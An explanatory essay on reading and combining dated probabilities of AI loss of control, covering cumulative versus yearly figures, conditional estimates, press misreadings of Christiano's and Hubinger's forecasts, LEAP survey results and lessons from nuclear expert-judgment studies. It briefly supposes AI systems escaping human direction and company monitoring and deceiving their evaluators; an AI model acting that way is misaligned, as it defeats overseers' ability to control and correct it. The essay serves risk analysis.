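# Interpreting and aggregating year-by-year probabilities of AI loss of control

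## What a dated probability of losing control of AI says

Loss of control of AI means that AI systems escape human direction and people cannot regain control. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is, and most who have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe gave a single figure with no date. In 2026 some of them began to add dates. On 9 September, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years.

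That looks simple enough, but the pair is easy to misread.

The 15% includes the 4%, because the three years from September 2026 contain the year ending in September 2027. The other 11 percentage points belong to the two years after that. Adding the two figures to get 19% counts the first year twice.

Is the risk rising, then? On average, yes, since 11 points over two years is 5.5 a year, against 4 in the first. But nothing in the pair fixes how the 11 points divide. Five and then six would be a steady climb. Nine and then two would be a peak followed by a drop, and a safeguard due in autumn 2028 would arrive after the worst of it. It is also a lot to read into a gap of a point and a half. Christiano offers the numbers as subjective beliefs that convey roughly how big the problem is, and disclaims "a model that produces precise or stable estimates". (Two months later his figure for the next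 year was about 10%, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported.)

Comparing Christiano's estimate with someone else's is harder still. The same week, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives the window as ten years. Hubinger's estimate is for extinction and Christiano's is not, so 10% in ten years is not necessarily a less alarming forecast than 15% in three. Suppose a third person gives loss of control a 15% chance over three years and 30% over ten, and thinks one in three such cases would end with everybody dead. That person puts the chance of extinction within ten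 years at 10%, and would roughly agree with both Hubinger and Christiano.

### The event and the condition

News reports often treat loss of control and human extinction as the same event. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) counted Christiano's statement as support for an extinction warning, although he treats mass death as a separate event that could follow a loss of control.

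"Loss of control" has no single meaning. In a Toronto lecture that Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*, Christiano described a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots", and in which a person who wanted to stop them would do no better than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Judging by a summary from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 defines loss of control more broadly, as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control, where regaining control may be expensive or even impossible. A rogue system that a company needed a month and a fortune to shut down would meet this definition but not Christiano's, so the broader event must be at least as probable, and perhaps much more so. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research,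 sorts scenarios by severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Anyone who quotes a probability should be able to say how severe and how persistent the event is.

A probability can also be conditional, meaning that it holds only if some stated thing happens. Christiano calls his September figures "all-things-considered", so they already allow for every course the world might take, including slowdowns and new laws. In his lectures he also spoke of "something like a coin flip", but only for a world that builds AI as fast and as easily as it can. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) opens by giving those odds for "the next year or so", although the lecture remarks it quotes include no date.

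### A belief about something that can happen only once

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children born there died before age six. Anyone could check his calculation. No such records exist for an irreversible loss of control, which has never happened and can happen only once, so it is unclear what the 4% is a percentage of.

A dated probability of losing control of AI is usually understood as a degree of belief. David Spiegelhalter, a statistician at Cambridge, illustrates this with a coin toss in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*. Before the toss, most people give heads a probability of one half. He then tosses the coin, looks at it, covers it, and asks for *your* probability of heads. Most people hesitate and repeat one half, although the coin has already landed and they are uncertain only because they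 haven't seen it. The number describes what a person knows, which is why Spiegelhalter speaks of "your" probability and not "the" probability. Two people with different information can give different numbers without either having made a mistake.

Philosophers have tried to use bets to make this precise. In the analysis from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), your degree of belief in an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. For Christiano's first year, that would be 4 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar. But the dollar may be of no use to the winner. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The standard fix is to ask what price you regard as fair, whether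 or not you would buy the ticket.

Some probabilities are still better than others. A person's probabilities must be coherent, meaning that they follow the rules of probability. For example, the probability of losing control of AI within three years can't be lower than the probability of losing it in the first of those years. They should also be calibrated, meaning that they match how often such events happen. Of the events to which a well-calibrated person gives a 4% probability, about one in 25 happens. Calibration is judged from a person's past forecasts, though, and a good record on elections may not carry over to an event like loss of control.

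Numbers are useful even if they are only beliefs, because words are more ambiguous. Spiegelhalter recalls that in 1961 the US military gave the planned invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success, which became "a fair chance" in the report that reached President Kennedy. In the main text of his statement, Christiano refers to "a meaningful risk". Without the number in the footnote, one reader might have taken that to mean 1% and another 40%.

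### Cumulative, interval and yearly figures

"The risk in year three" can mean at least two things, and a table of invented numbers shows how much they can differ. It covers 100 equally likely futures, starting from today. People lose control of AI during the first year in 10 of them, during the second year in 18, and during the third year in another 18. In the remaining 54, people still have control after three years.

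| Year | Cumulative: lost by the end of this year | Interval: lost during this year, seen from today | Yearly hazard: lost during this year, if not before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 28% | 18% | 20% |
| 3 | 46% | 18% | 25% |

The cumulative probability, F(t), is a running total, so it can never fall. Christiano's 4% and 15% are both cumulative. The survival probability is 1 − F(t), here 90%, 72% and 54%. The interval probability is the increase from one cumulative figure to the next, which is the share of all 100 courses in which humans lose control in that year.

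The yearly hazard leaves out the courses in which control has already been lost. Of the 90 that reach the second year with control intact, 18 fail during it, or one in five. Of the 72 that reach the third, 18 fail, or one in four. The interval figures are therefore the same for both years while the hazard rises, so two people reading the same table could disagree about whether the risk is growing. The relevant figure is 25% for someone who has to decide what to do at the start of the third year with control intact. The two columns are nearly the same when the figures are only a few per cent a year, but they differ more at the levels some researchers now give.

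### Odds, means and medians

Odds express a probability as the ratio of the chance that an event happens to the chance that it does not. A probability of 4% is odds of 4 to 96, or 1 to 24, and 15% is 3 to 17. Odds are most useful for probabilities near 0% or 100%. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. That is odds of 9,999 to 1, while 99% is odds of 99 to 1. His estimate therefore implies a hundredth of the chance of avoiding catastrophe that 99% does, although the two percentages look almost the same.

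A summary of several people's probabilities can depend heavily on how their answers are combined. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, the median (the middle answer in order of size) is 5%. The mean (the total divided by the number of answers) is 16%, mostly because of the 62% answer.

Real surveys look much like this. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A journalist could honestly write that researchers see a risk of one in twenty, or of one in six. The same paper also reports a survey that put a similar question to the audience of a public event at Harvard before it began, and both the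 median and the mean were about 50%. The agreement between the two figures does not show that the audience was representative, since its members had chosen to attend.

### Why the date matters

Grace and colleagues' question did not specify a date. People in the field call this kind of estimate p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and it has well-known faults. "Doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human power, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating the probability. A careful definition would remove the vagueness, but people still could not use an undated probability to decide when to act.

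Suppose a government has two advisers, and each gives loss of control a probability of 20%. One puts 15 of the 20 points before the end of 2029, while the other puts 1 point there and spreads the remaining 19 over the rest of the century. In 2027 the government can spend its effort either on powers to halt a dangerous training run or on university posts that will produce results in fifteen years. The advisers should disagree sharply about which to choose, but you couldn't tell that from their identical p(doom). Adding a very distant date to the probability hardly helps, because it leaves the timing almost as open. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of 3%, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an outstanding record) gave it 0.38%. Almost all of either probability could fall before 2035, or almost all of it after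 2070.

Timing is also central to Christiano's reasons for worry. OpenAI has predicted that AI able to fully automate AI research might exist within 18 months, and his own guess is several months to several years. He thinks algorithms could improve more in the six months after that point than they have in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If he is right, much of the danger is concentrated around the time AI research becomes fully automated, and a safeguard introduced a year later may be useless.

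A dated estimate can also be checked against what happens. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* criticizes p(doom) for having "no settlement date", and an estimate for a particular year does have one. But if people still have control in September 2027, someone who gave a 4% probability of losing it will have given that outcome a 96% chance, and someone who said 0.4% will have given it 99.6%. The outcome would barely distinguish between these two estimates, though it would count noticeably against an estimate of 50%. Dating the estimates therefore only partly answers the criticism, and it does not address the essay's other objection, that there is no set of similar past events from which to calculate a rate.

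*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from AI as Normal Technology, concludes that governments should not base policy on these numbers, because there is no such set and no tested theory. The Cosmos essay adds that governments prepare for pandemics without a headline probability, by backing several approaches and preferring steps they can reverse. That seems a good reply to anyone who claims that governments cannot act without a number, but it is weaker on when they should act. A government that leaves a costly safeguard until 2030 has acted as though the risk before then were tolerable, and it is better to write that judgement down where others can challenge it.

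### From a footnote to a procedure

Geoffrey Hinton, who has himself given a range of 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Structured expert judgment is a planned way to collect such guesses from experts (elicitation) and combine them, using documented rules that others can inspect. Specialists in nuclear safety and epidemiology use it when a decision cannot wait for data. The organisers define the event and the period in writing before anyone answers. They choose experts by stated criteria, collect each person's numbers and reasons, and may test the experts on questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. They combine the answers by a rule chosen beforehand and keep enough of a record for an outsider to redo the arithmetic.

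This can remove mistakes unrelated to evidence, such as averaging probabilities from two people who were thinking of different events. But it does not supply missing evidence, and AI as Normal Technology is right that no amount of training produces good forecasts where there is little evidence.

For yearly probabilities of losing control, the work runs in this order:

1. Read the estimates that people have already published, noting the event, the period and any condition.
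2. Choose the experts and run the panel.
3. Ask each expert for a probability in each year.
4. Check that each person's numbers fit together.
5. Convert the dated probabilities into yearly hazards.
6. Score the experts on questions with known answers.
7. Combine their separate curves.
8. Report the result, and revise it as evidence comes in.
9. Judge which decisions the result can support.

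## Reading the estimates already published

Most people meet these estimates in a headline or a second-hand summary, and reporters often drop the date or the condition. Before comparing two figures, write down six things about each:

1. Who said it, in what words, and in what capacity. Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he spoke as a private citizen, so his numbers are not OpenAI's.
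2. On what day. The window starts then, and opinions have moved fast. According to Constantin, hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month helped to change Christiano's view. Nobody who answered a survey in June had seen them.
3. About which event. Extinction, a takeover and an accident that kills 50 people are all "AI catastrophes" in somebody's usage.
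4. Over which window, with both ends. "By 2030" can mean before that year starts or before it finishes.
5. Under which condition, if any.
6. As a point, a bound or an impression. 15% is a point. "More than 10%" is a bound, and someone who believes 11% can say it as truthfully as someone who believes 60%. "A high risk" is an impression. Some statements contain no probability at all. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. That has an event and a window, but "could" covers anything from 1% to 99%.

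The table does this for some prominent estimates of 2026. Alex Turner is an AI safety researcher. LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

| Speaker and date | Event | Window | Condition | Estimate and form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 9 September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | None (all-things-considered) | 4%; 15% (points) |
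| Christiano, 9 November | AI takeover | Three years | None stated | "High risk" (impression) |
| Christiano, November lectures | AI takeover | None in the sentence; probably three years | Fastest and easiest development | "Something like a coin flip" (rough point) |
| Christiano, November lectures | Misalignment ends normal life | One year | None stated | "Maybe 20 percent" (rough point) |
| Christiano, 16 November | AI takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% (order of magnitude) |
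| Christiano, 16 November | AI takeover | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers much | "Significantly more than" 10% (lower bound) |
| Christiano, 16 November | Superintelligence exists | One year | No slowdown | "Maybe a 1/3 chance" (rough point) |
| Hubinger, September | AI causes human extinction | Ten years | None reported | More than 10% (lower bound) |
| Turner, by November | Extinction or takeover (press wording varies) | Ten years | None reported | One in three (point) |
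| LEAP experts, May–June | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | By 2030; 2050; 2100 | Slow AI progress | 0.08%; 1%; 2% (medians) |
| LEAP experts, May–June | The same | By 2030; 2050; 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 1%; 5%; 10% (medians) |
| LEAP experts, May–June | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By the end of 2050 | None | 62% (median) |

Turner's row shows why the speaker's own words matter. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) links to earlier coverage of "a separate estimate of AI takeover risk", but the linked article is about AI's ten-year risk of "killing humanity". If Turner's one in three is for extinction, it is consistent with Hubinger's "more than 10%" and more specific. If it is for takeover, Turner might be less worried about extinction than Hubinger is. Readers should find Turner's original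 statement before averaging the estimate with any others.

### Four numbers in eight days

Christiano gave this year's Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, on 9, 10 and 11 November, according to the AI Safety Foundation's programme, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. Patel's interview with him came out on 16 November. Over those eight days, a reader could have found him quoted at 10%, 20%, one in three and one in two. The four figures are for three different events, and two of them apply only if nobody slows down, so the differences don't show that he keeps changing his mind.

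When Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked how likely AI systems were to take over or disempower humanity, Christiano put it at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". The headline on Constantin's article shortens this to "about 10%", which is fair, but Christiano's wording is less precise because he was choosing between two orders of magnitude. His September figure of 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1% when measured by ratio (10 is 2.5 times 4, while 4 is 4 times 1). So the interview alone doesn't show that he had more than doubled his estimate in two months, although he may well have (a later section treats the change as a revision).

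Christiano's one in three is the chance of superintelligence (AI systems much better than humans at almost everything) within a year if developers do not slow down. This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, so people could still be in control afterwards, though he doubts they would be. In his September statement, he wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence they build without more robust alignment, meaning better methods for making AI pursue what its developers intend. If six in ten of the futures with superintelligence within a year also had a takeover in that year, the chance of takeover without a slowdown would be 20%, which fits his "significantly more than" 10% for developers who go full speed ahead.

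Lists of doom estimates quite often include forecasts of capability, which are worth checking for. In a later episode, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asks how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil says around 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50%. Neither figure is a probability that anything goes wrong. They also discussed how well such systems might treat people.

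The 20% estimate covers the broadest event of the four. As Wilkins quotes him, Christiano gave "maybe 20 percent" to AI misalignment preventing you from living normally within a year, whether because you are dead or enslaved or because of "collateral damage". An AI attack that cut off electricity for months before engineers contained it would count, even though people would still be in control at the end. If both one-year figures are all-things-considered estimates, events like that presumably account for most of the gap between 10% and 20%. The broader event doesn't fully contain the narrower one, because a takeover might leave daily life undisturbed for a while. The headline on Wilkins's article includes "dead or enslaved" but omits the collateral damage, so a reader would take the 20% as the probability of something much worse than what Christiano described.

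### Which window goes with the coin flip

Press reports disagree about the period Christiano's estimate covers. Wilkins has "over the next year or so". EconoTimes and Wells both give three years, but in the reporter's own words. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, puts the chance of a disastrous end at 50% if "we press ahead as fast as we can", and gives no period. In the sentence that Wilkins quotes, Christiano specifies only how AI is built ("as quickly as we can, in the easiest way we can"), not a period.

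Three years is still by far the better reading. Christiano opened the lecture by saying there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he called the lecture's most important sentence. In Wells's account, Christiano mentions the coin flip a moment later to explain what "high" means.

His other numbers also count against a one-year window. A week later he put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at one in three if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, it can't be more likely than superintelligence, so a 50% chance of takeover in the same year on the same path is too high. This isn't proof, because a weaker system might manage a takeover and "as quickly as we can" may be faster than the current pace. Anyone who wants to use the 50% estimate in a calculation should check the recording of the first lecture, which the AI Safety Foundation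 has put online, or label the three-year window as inferred.

The order of quotations in an article is a poor guide to which remark belongs with which estimate. Wilkins prints the remark that "the risk remains exceptionally high" straight after the 20%, while Wells prints it after the coin flip. Unless Christiano said it twice, at least one of them quoted the lecture out of order.

### What a condition does to a number

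An all-things-considered estimate is a weighted average of conditional ones. Let *q* be the probability that developers take the fastest path, *a* the probability of a takeover within three years if they do, and *b* the probability if they don't. The overall probability is then

*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*.

The coin flip gives *a* = 50%. In September Christiano's overall three-year figure was 15%, for an event close enough to a takeover that the two can stand in for each other here. Even if every slower path were perfectly safe (*b* = 0), *q* could be no more than 30%, because 30% of 50% already makes 15%. And he does not think the slower paths are safe, since he calls the risk exceptionally high "even with realistic policy responses". If *b* were 8%, *q* would be one in six:

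1/6 × 50% + 5/6 × 8% = 15%.

So either Christiano considered the fastest path fairly unlikely, or his 15% was out of date by November. Both are possible, since Wells reports that he hopes governments will slow AI development sharply, and the interview suggests that his short-term figure had gone up. If his overall three-year figure had doubled to 30% by then, *q* could be as high as 60%.

Quoting the coin flip as Christiano's forecast therefore more than triples the only all-things-considered figure he has published for three years. A minister who reads "15%" and decides that the risk is tolerable makes the opposite mistake, because the 15% already includes some chance that ministers will be alarmed enough to act. The conditional figures are the useful ones for deciding whether to slow development, because the difference between *a* and *b* is how much slowing down would reduce the risk,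 which is 42 percentage points in the example.

People who repeat an estimate also sometimes change its conditions. EconoTimes describes the coin flip as applying if AI companies "fail to take proactive steps", which is not the same as building AI as fast and as easily as possible. The companies might take no steps and still go slowly because a government made them, or they might take several useful precautions and keep racing. Mowshowitz correctly reports the one-year figure for full speed as a conditional, then adds in passing that a slowdown seems unlikely. That may be right, but it is Mowshowitz's judgement about *q*, and a hasty reader will conclude that Christiano's overall estimate is well above 10%.

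### How dates go astray

In the most quoted line of the lectures, which included no date, Christiano told the audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) stays close to his words. Wilkins writes that AI accidents will become the most likely cause of death "in a matter of ...", and the subheading of Wells's article is "AI will probably kill most of us".

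Neither conclusion follows, because the statement covers the rest of people's lives and the most likely cause of death can have a probability below 50%. Suppose someone has a 25% chance of eventually dying of cancer and a smaller chance of dying of any other ordinary cause. A 26% chance of dying in an AI accident, spread over several decades, would make the statement true for that person.

A quotation can also mislead readers about timing if it is cut short. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes Christiano on "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months". Wells quotes more of the passage, in which Christiano adds that much of the risk is further out. That agrees with the September pair, where 11 of the 15 points fall after the first year.

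The same articles contain smaller errors. Gibbs dates the opening lecture to Tuesday, but the programme lists it on Monday. Wells gives Monday in the text and Tuesday in the subheading. EconoTimes says the lectures ran until 13 November, two days after they ended. These errors don't affect a three-year forecast, but reporters who get the date of a public event wrong by a day, in the week it happened, can also get the end date of a forecast wrong.

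The confusion was worse in September. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger's estimate followed. Franzen attributes the warning to Coxon and the estimate, a probability of more than 10% for human extinction within the next decade, to Hubinger. Coxon then went on television. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon told viewers the human species might not be here in five years.

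A headline in which Coxon gives humanity a 10% chance of dying out by 2030 combines Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's date, making a claim that neither of them made. It is also much more alarming than Hubinger's estimate. If 10 percentage points are spread evenly over ten years from September 2026, only about four fall before the end of 2030, so putting all ten in that period more than doubles the risk per year. The headline also presents Hubinger's figure, which is a lower bound, as a point estimate.

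The date is also off, because five years from September 2026 ends in September 2031, while the full title of Marcus's essay has "by 2030". The difference doesn't affect Marcus's argument that the scenario is not going to happen, but it would matter to anyone who copied the date into a table.

Marcus makes a useful point about reading insiders when he argues that Coxon sometimes speaks outside his own expertise. Coxon worked at the two companies for about three years, so he is a good witness to what people there think, but whether they are right about extinction is a separate question. Only "there is a 10% chance" is a forecast, and it needs a different kind of evidence from "many of my colleagues are frightened."

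### How much the threshold matters

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises the results of LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The results show how much a probability depends on the size of the event. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The panel also estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, meaning that more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period are dead by its end. For 2050, the median expert put this chance at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

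A journalist could honestly report from this one survey that experts think an AI disaster is more likely than not, or that they think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, because the survey used two very different thresholds. The higher one is the death of ten per cent of the world's population, which is over 800 million people, some 16 million times the 50 deaths that satisfy the lower one. A failed power grid or a very expensive cyberattack would also meet the lower threshold, even if nobody died. Forecasters named cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure most often as causes.

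The threshold can even reverse which group looks more worried. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave extinction from AI a far lower probability than AI experts did. On LEAP's smaller event, the median superforecaster gave 70%, which was higher than the experts, while the general public gave 35%, far below both. It therefore makes little sense to call superforecasters optimistic about AI without specifying the event.

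LEAP's two scenarios are conditions, and the experts' answers depend heavily on them. In the slow scenario AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's probability of catastrophe is:

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
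| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The roughly fivefold increase given in the summary is right for 2050 and 2100 but well below the increase for 2030. The speed of progress matters much less for ordinary harms. The same experts expect Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, about one and a half times as much.

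Each catastrophe median is conditional on one scenario, so calculating an overall figure requires a probability for each scenario. Someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, with nothing in between, would get 2% by 2050, or 4% with those weights reversed.

The timing estimates for the smaller event are also conditional, though less obviously. Experts gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031, assuming it happens by 2050 at all. They put the chance of it happening by 2050 at 62%, so their unconditional figures are nearer 31% for 2035 and 16% for 2031. These are approximate, since multiplying two medians doesn't generally give the median of the product, but they are much closer to what the experts believe than "50% by 2035" is.

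The survey also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause. With rapid progress, the median estimate by 2100 was 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone. The organisers also calculated AI risk as a share of each expert's total risk, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Some respondents argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. For them, "caused by AI" excludes almost nothing, while for others it excludes most pandemics and wars. The wording of the cause can therefore change an estimate, much as the number of deaths can.

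Loss of control does not simply fall between LEAP's two thresholds. A rogue system could do $100 billion of damage before its developer shut it down. People could also kill a tenth of humanity with an AI-designed weapon while remaining in full control of the AI, and a takeover could in principle kill nobody. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people than about AI killing everyone, and LEAP has a related estimate. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies become authoritarian by 2040. That would be a political disaster but not a loss of control in this sense.

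Matching the events removes some of the disagreement, but not all of it. Christiano's 15% over three years is for losing control, and the experts' 1% by 2030 with rapid progress is for mass death. For both to be right, no more than about one takeover in 15 could kill a tenth of the population by 2030. Christiano told his Toronto audience that many deaths during or shortly after a takeover were "reasonably likely". Even with generous allowances for deaths after 2030, he is clearly more pessimistic than LEAP's median expert was in June.

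The exact wording of a question can decide whether an event counts. The median expert also gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034 that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Most people would call that a government restricting an AI model for safety, but it did not count because the question was about initial release and the models were already out. A panel on loss of control will face similar near misses, and the wording of its questions will matter much more.

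### Low risk now, over 10% in a decade

In November 2025 Hubinger, who posts as evhub, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", but that he remained very worried about alignment in the future. Ten months later he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. The favorable assessment is compatible with that estimate because it covered only the models that existed then, and most of the models that matter to a ten-year forecast don't exist yet.

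"Current models are low risk" is compatible with "more than 10% in a decade" because the first claim is only about the start of the decade, and most of the risk can come later. Suppose the chance of extinction, as seen from today, is 0.1% in the first year, 0.5% in each of the next three and 1.6% in each of the last six. The total over the decade is 11.2%, with less than a hundredth of it in the first year. (A later section converts figures like these into yearly hazards.)

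Whether the figure stays low depends on why it is low. Outside reviewers might agree with a company that its current models pose little risk, but mainly because the models aren't yet capable enough to cause catastrophic harm, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training.

A model's inability to do harm would justify accepting the low figure today, but it would be a poor reason to extend that figure to later models, because the inability disappears as models become more capable. Christiano's estimates for the coming year depend on how quickly that could happen. If alignment training kept the risk low instead, some of the protection might carry over to the next model.

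## Choosing experts and running the panel

The published estimates are hard to compare because they are answers to different questions. The obvious remedy is to ask a chosen group of people the same question. Nuclear engineers have done this for half a century, because there have also been too few reactor meltdowns to estimate their probability from past frequency. They made several mistakes that an AI panel could easily repeat.

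### Error bands that were too narrow

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, better known as WASH-1400. To estimate the probability that a reactor's core would melt, the study team broke the accident into smaller failures, such as a pipe bursting or a pump failing to start, gave each a probability, and combined them. Nobody had done this on such a scale before, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Failure records didn't cover everything, so the team filled the gaps with experts' judgement. In *Expert judgement*, Goossens and Cooke call WASH-1400 the first study to use such judgements extensively.

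The reception was hostile, and the NRC commissioned a review. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bands were too narrow. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the treatment of common-cause failure, where one event disables several safeguards together. Suppose two pumps each fail once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 demands. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops both, such as a fire in shared cabling, both fail about once in 1,000. An AI panel would make the same mistake if it assumed that two monitoring systems built on the same model fail independently.

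Even the study's defenders thought it was overconfident. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12, so reactors were safer than it claimed, but that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

Lewis and colleagues also found the report so unclear that reviewers struggled to follow any calculation through it. Most people read only the executive summary, which did too little to convey the uncertainty. The NRC said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, in a statement quoted by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power.

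The reviewers still thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. WASH-1400 had ranked small leaks and human error among the important causes of accidents, and the reviewers complained that regulators' priorities did not reflect this. Six months later, in March 1979, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. WASH-1400's ranking of causes was more useful than its estimate of the total risk, and a panel on loss of control may likewise learn more from its members' accounts of how people would lose control than from their average probability.

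### Training, interviews and written reasons

In the 1980s the NRC reassessed severe accidents at five plants in a report called NUREG-1150. Goossens and Cooke call it the first attempt at a structured procedure for the whole process of questioning experts. The organisers trained panel members to express their uncertainty as probabilities, gave them time to study the issues, interviewed each one separately, and recorded the reasons for their numbers. When a draft came out in 1989, the NRC commissioned a peer review.

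*Formal Expert Judgement* (Simola, Mengolini and Bolado-Lavin, 2005) outlines a general procedure based on NUREG-1150 and two others. The organisers train the experts, let them work alone, and then interview them. Substantive experts know the subject, while normative experts know how to turn knowledge into probabilities, and they run the training and interviews. Both are needed because someone may know a lot about how language models deceive their evaluators without ever having had to decide whether a probability is 2% or 6%.

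Written reasons matter because experts can give the same number for different reasons. Suppose two experts both put the probability of loss of control over three years at 10%. One expects very capable AI within a year but trusts companies to monitor it. The other doubts that such AI will arrive soon but thinks monitoring would fail if it did. If an AI then escaped a company's monitoring, that should raise the first expert's estimate much more than the second's, and the organisers can only know this if they asked both experts for their reasons.

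Panels can be small. Simola and colleagues cite an argument for using three to five experts, because adding more soon brings little gain in accuracy, even under generous assumptions about their independence. Goossens and Cooke report that past studies used between four and twenty experts, each of whom needed between a few hours and a week, and that a whole study took between one person-month and one person-year. A larger panel is still worthwhile if the aim is to show the spread of opinion, which five people can't do.

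### How one expert moved the average

In the 1980s, two teams estimated earthquake risk at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) covered most of the same ones. Both used many experts and careful procedures, yet their mean estimates differed widely at most sites. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) point out in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that the medians were much closer.

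Livermore's "attenuation experts" judged how quickly shaking fades with distance from an earthquake. Part of the explanation was the fifth expert, whose model predicted much stronger shaking than the others' did. According to a reviewer's comment on guidance from the US Department of Energy (DOE, 1992), including him raised an approximate mean of the peak ground acceleration by 25 to 40%. The effect on probabilities would be larger. If shaking twice as strong is four times as rare, a rise of 25 to 40% makes any given level of shaking about 1.6 to 2 times as likely.

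Livermore's mean generally lay above the 85th percentile of its own distribution. DOE concluded that nobody should use either study's mean curve directly. It told its sites to use the medians instead, leaving out expert 5, and to apply a correction factor to approximate a mean.

Expert 5 explains only part of the difference between the two studies' results. EPRI organised its earthquake specialists in teams, whereas Livermore questioned individuals. EPRI's own analysts also supplied a weighted set of ground-motion models, while Livermore's experts supplied a larger and more varied set. Livermore later questioned its experts again, more carefully, about uncertainty. Many narrowed their ranges, expert 5 changed his model, and the preliminary mean for one South Carolina site fell significantly. But NRC's *Issue 194* notes that Livermore's revised estimates stayed systematically higher than EPRI's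 for the rarer earthquakes.

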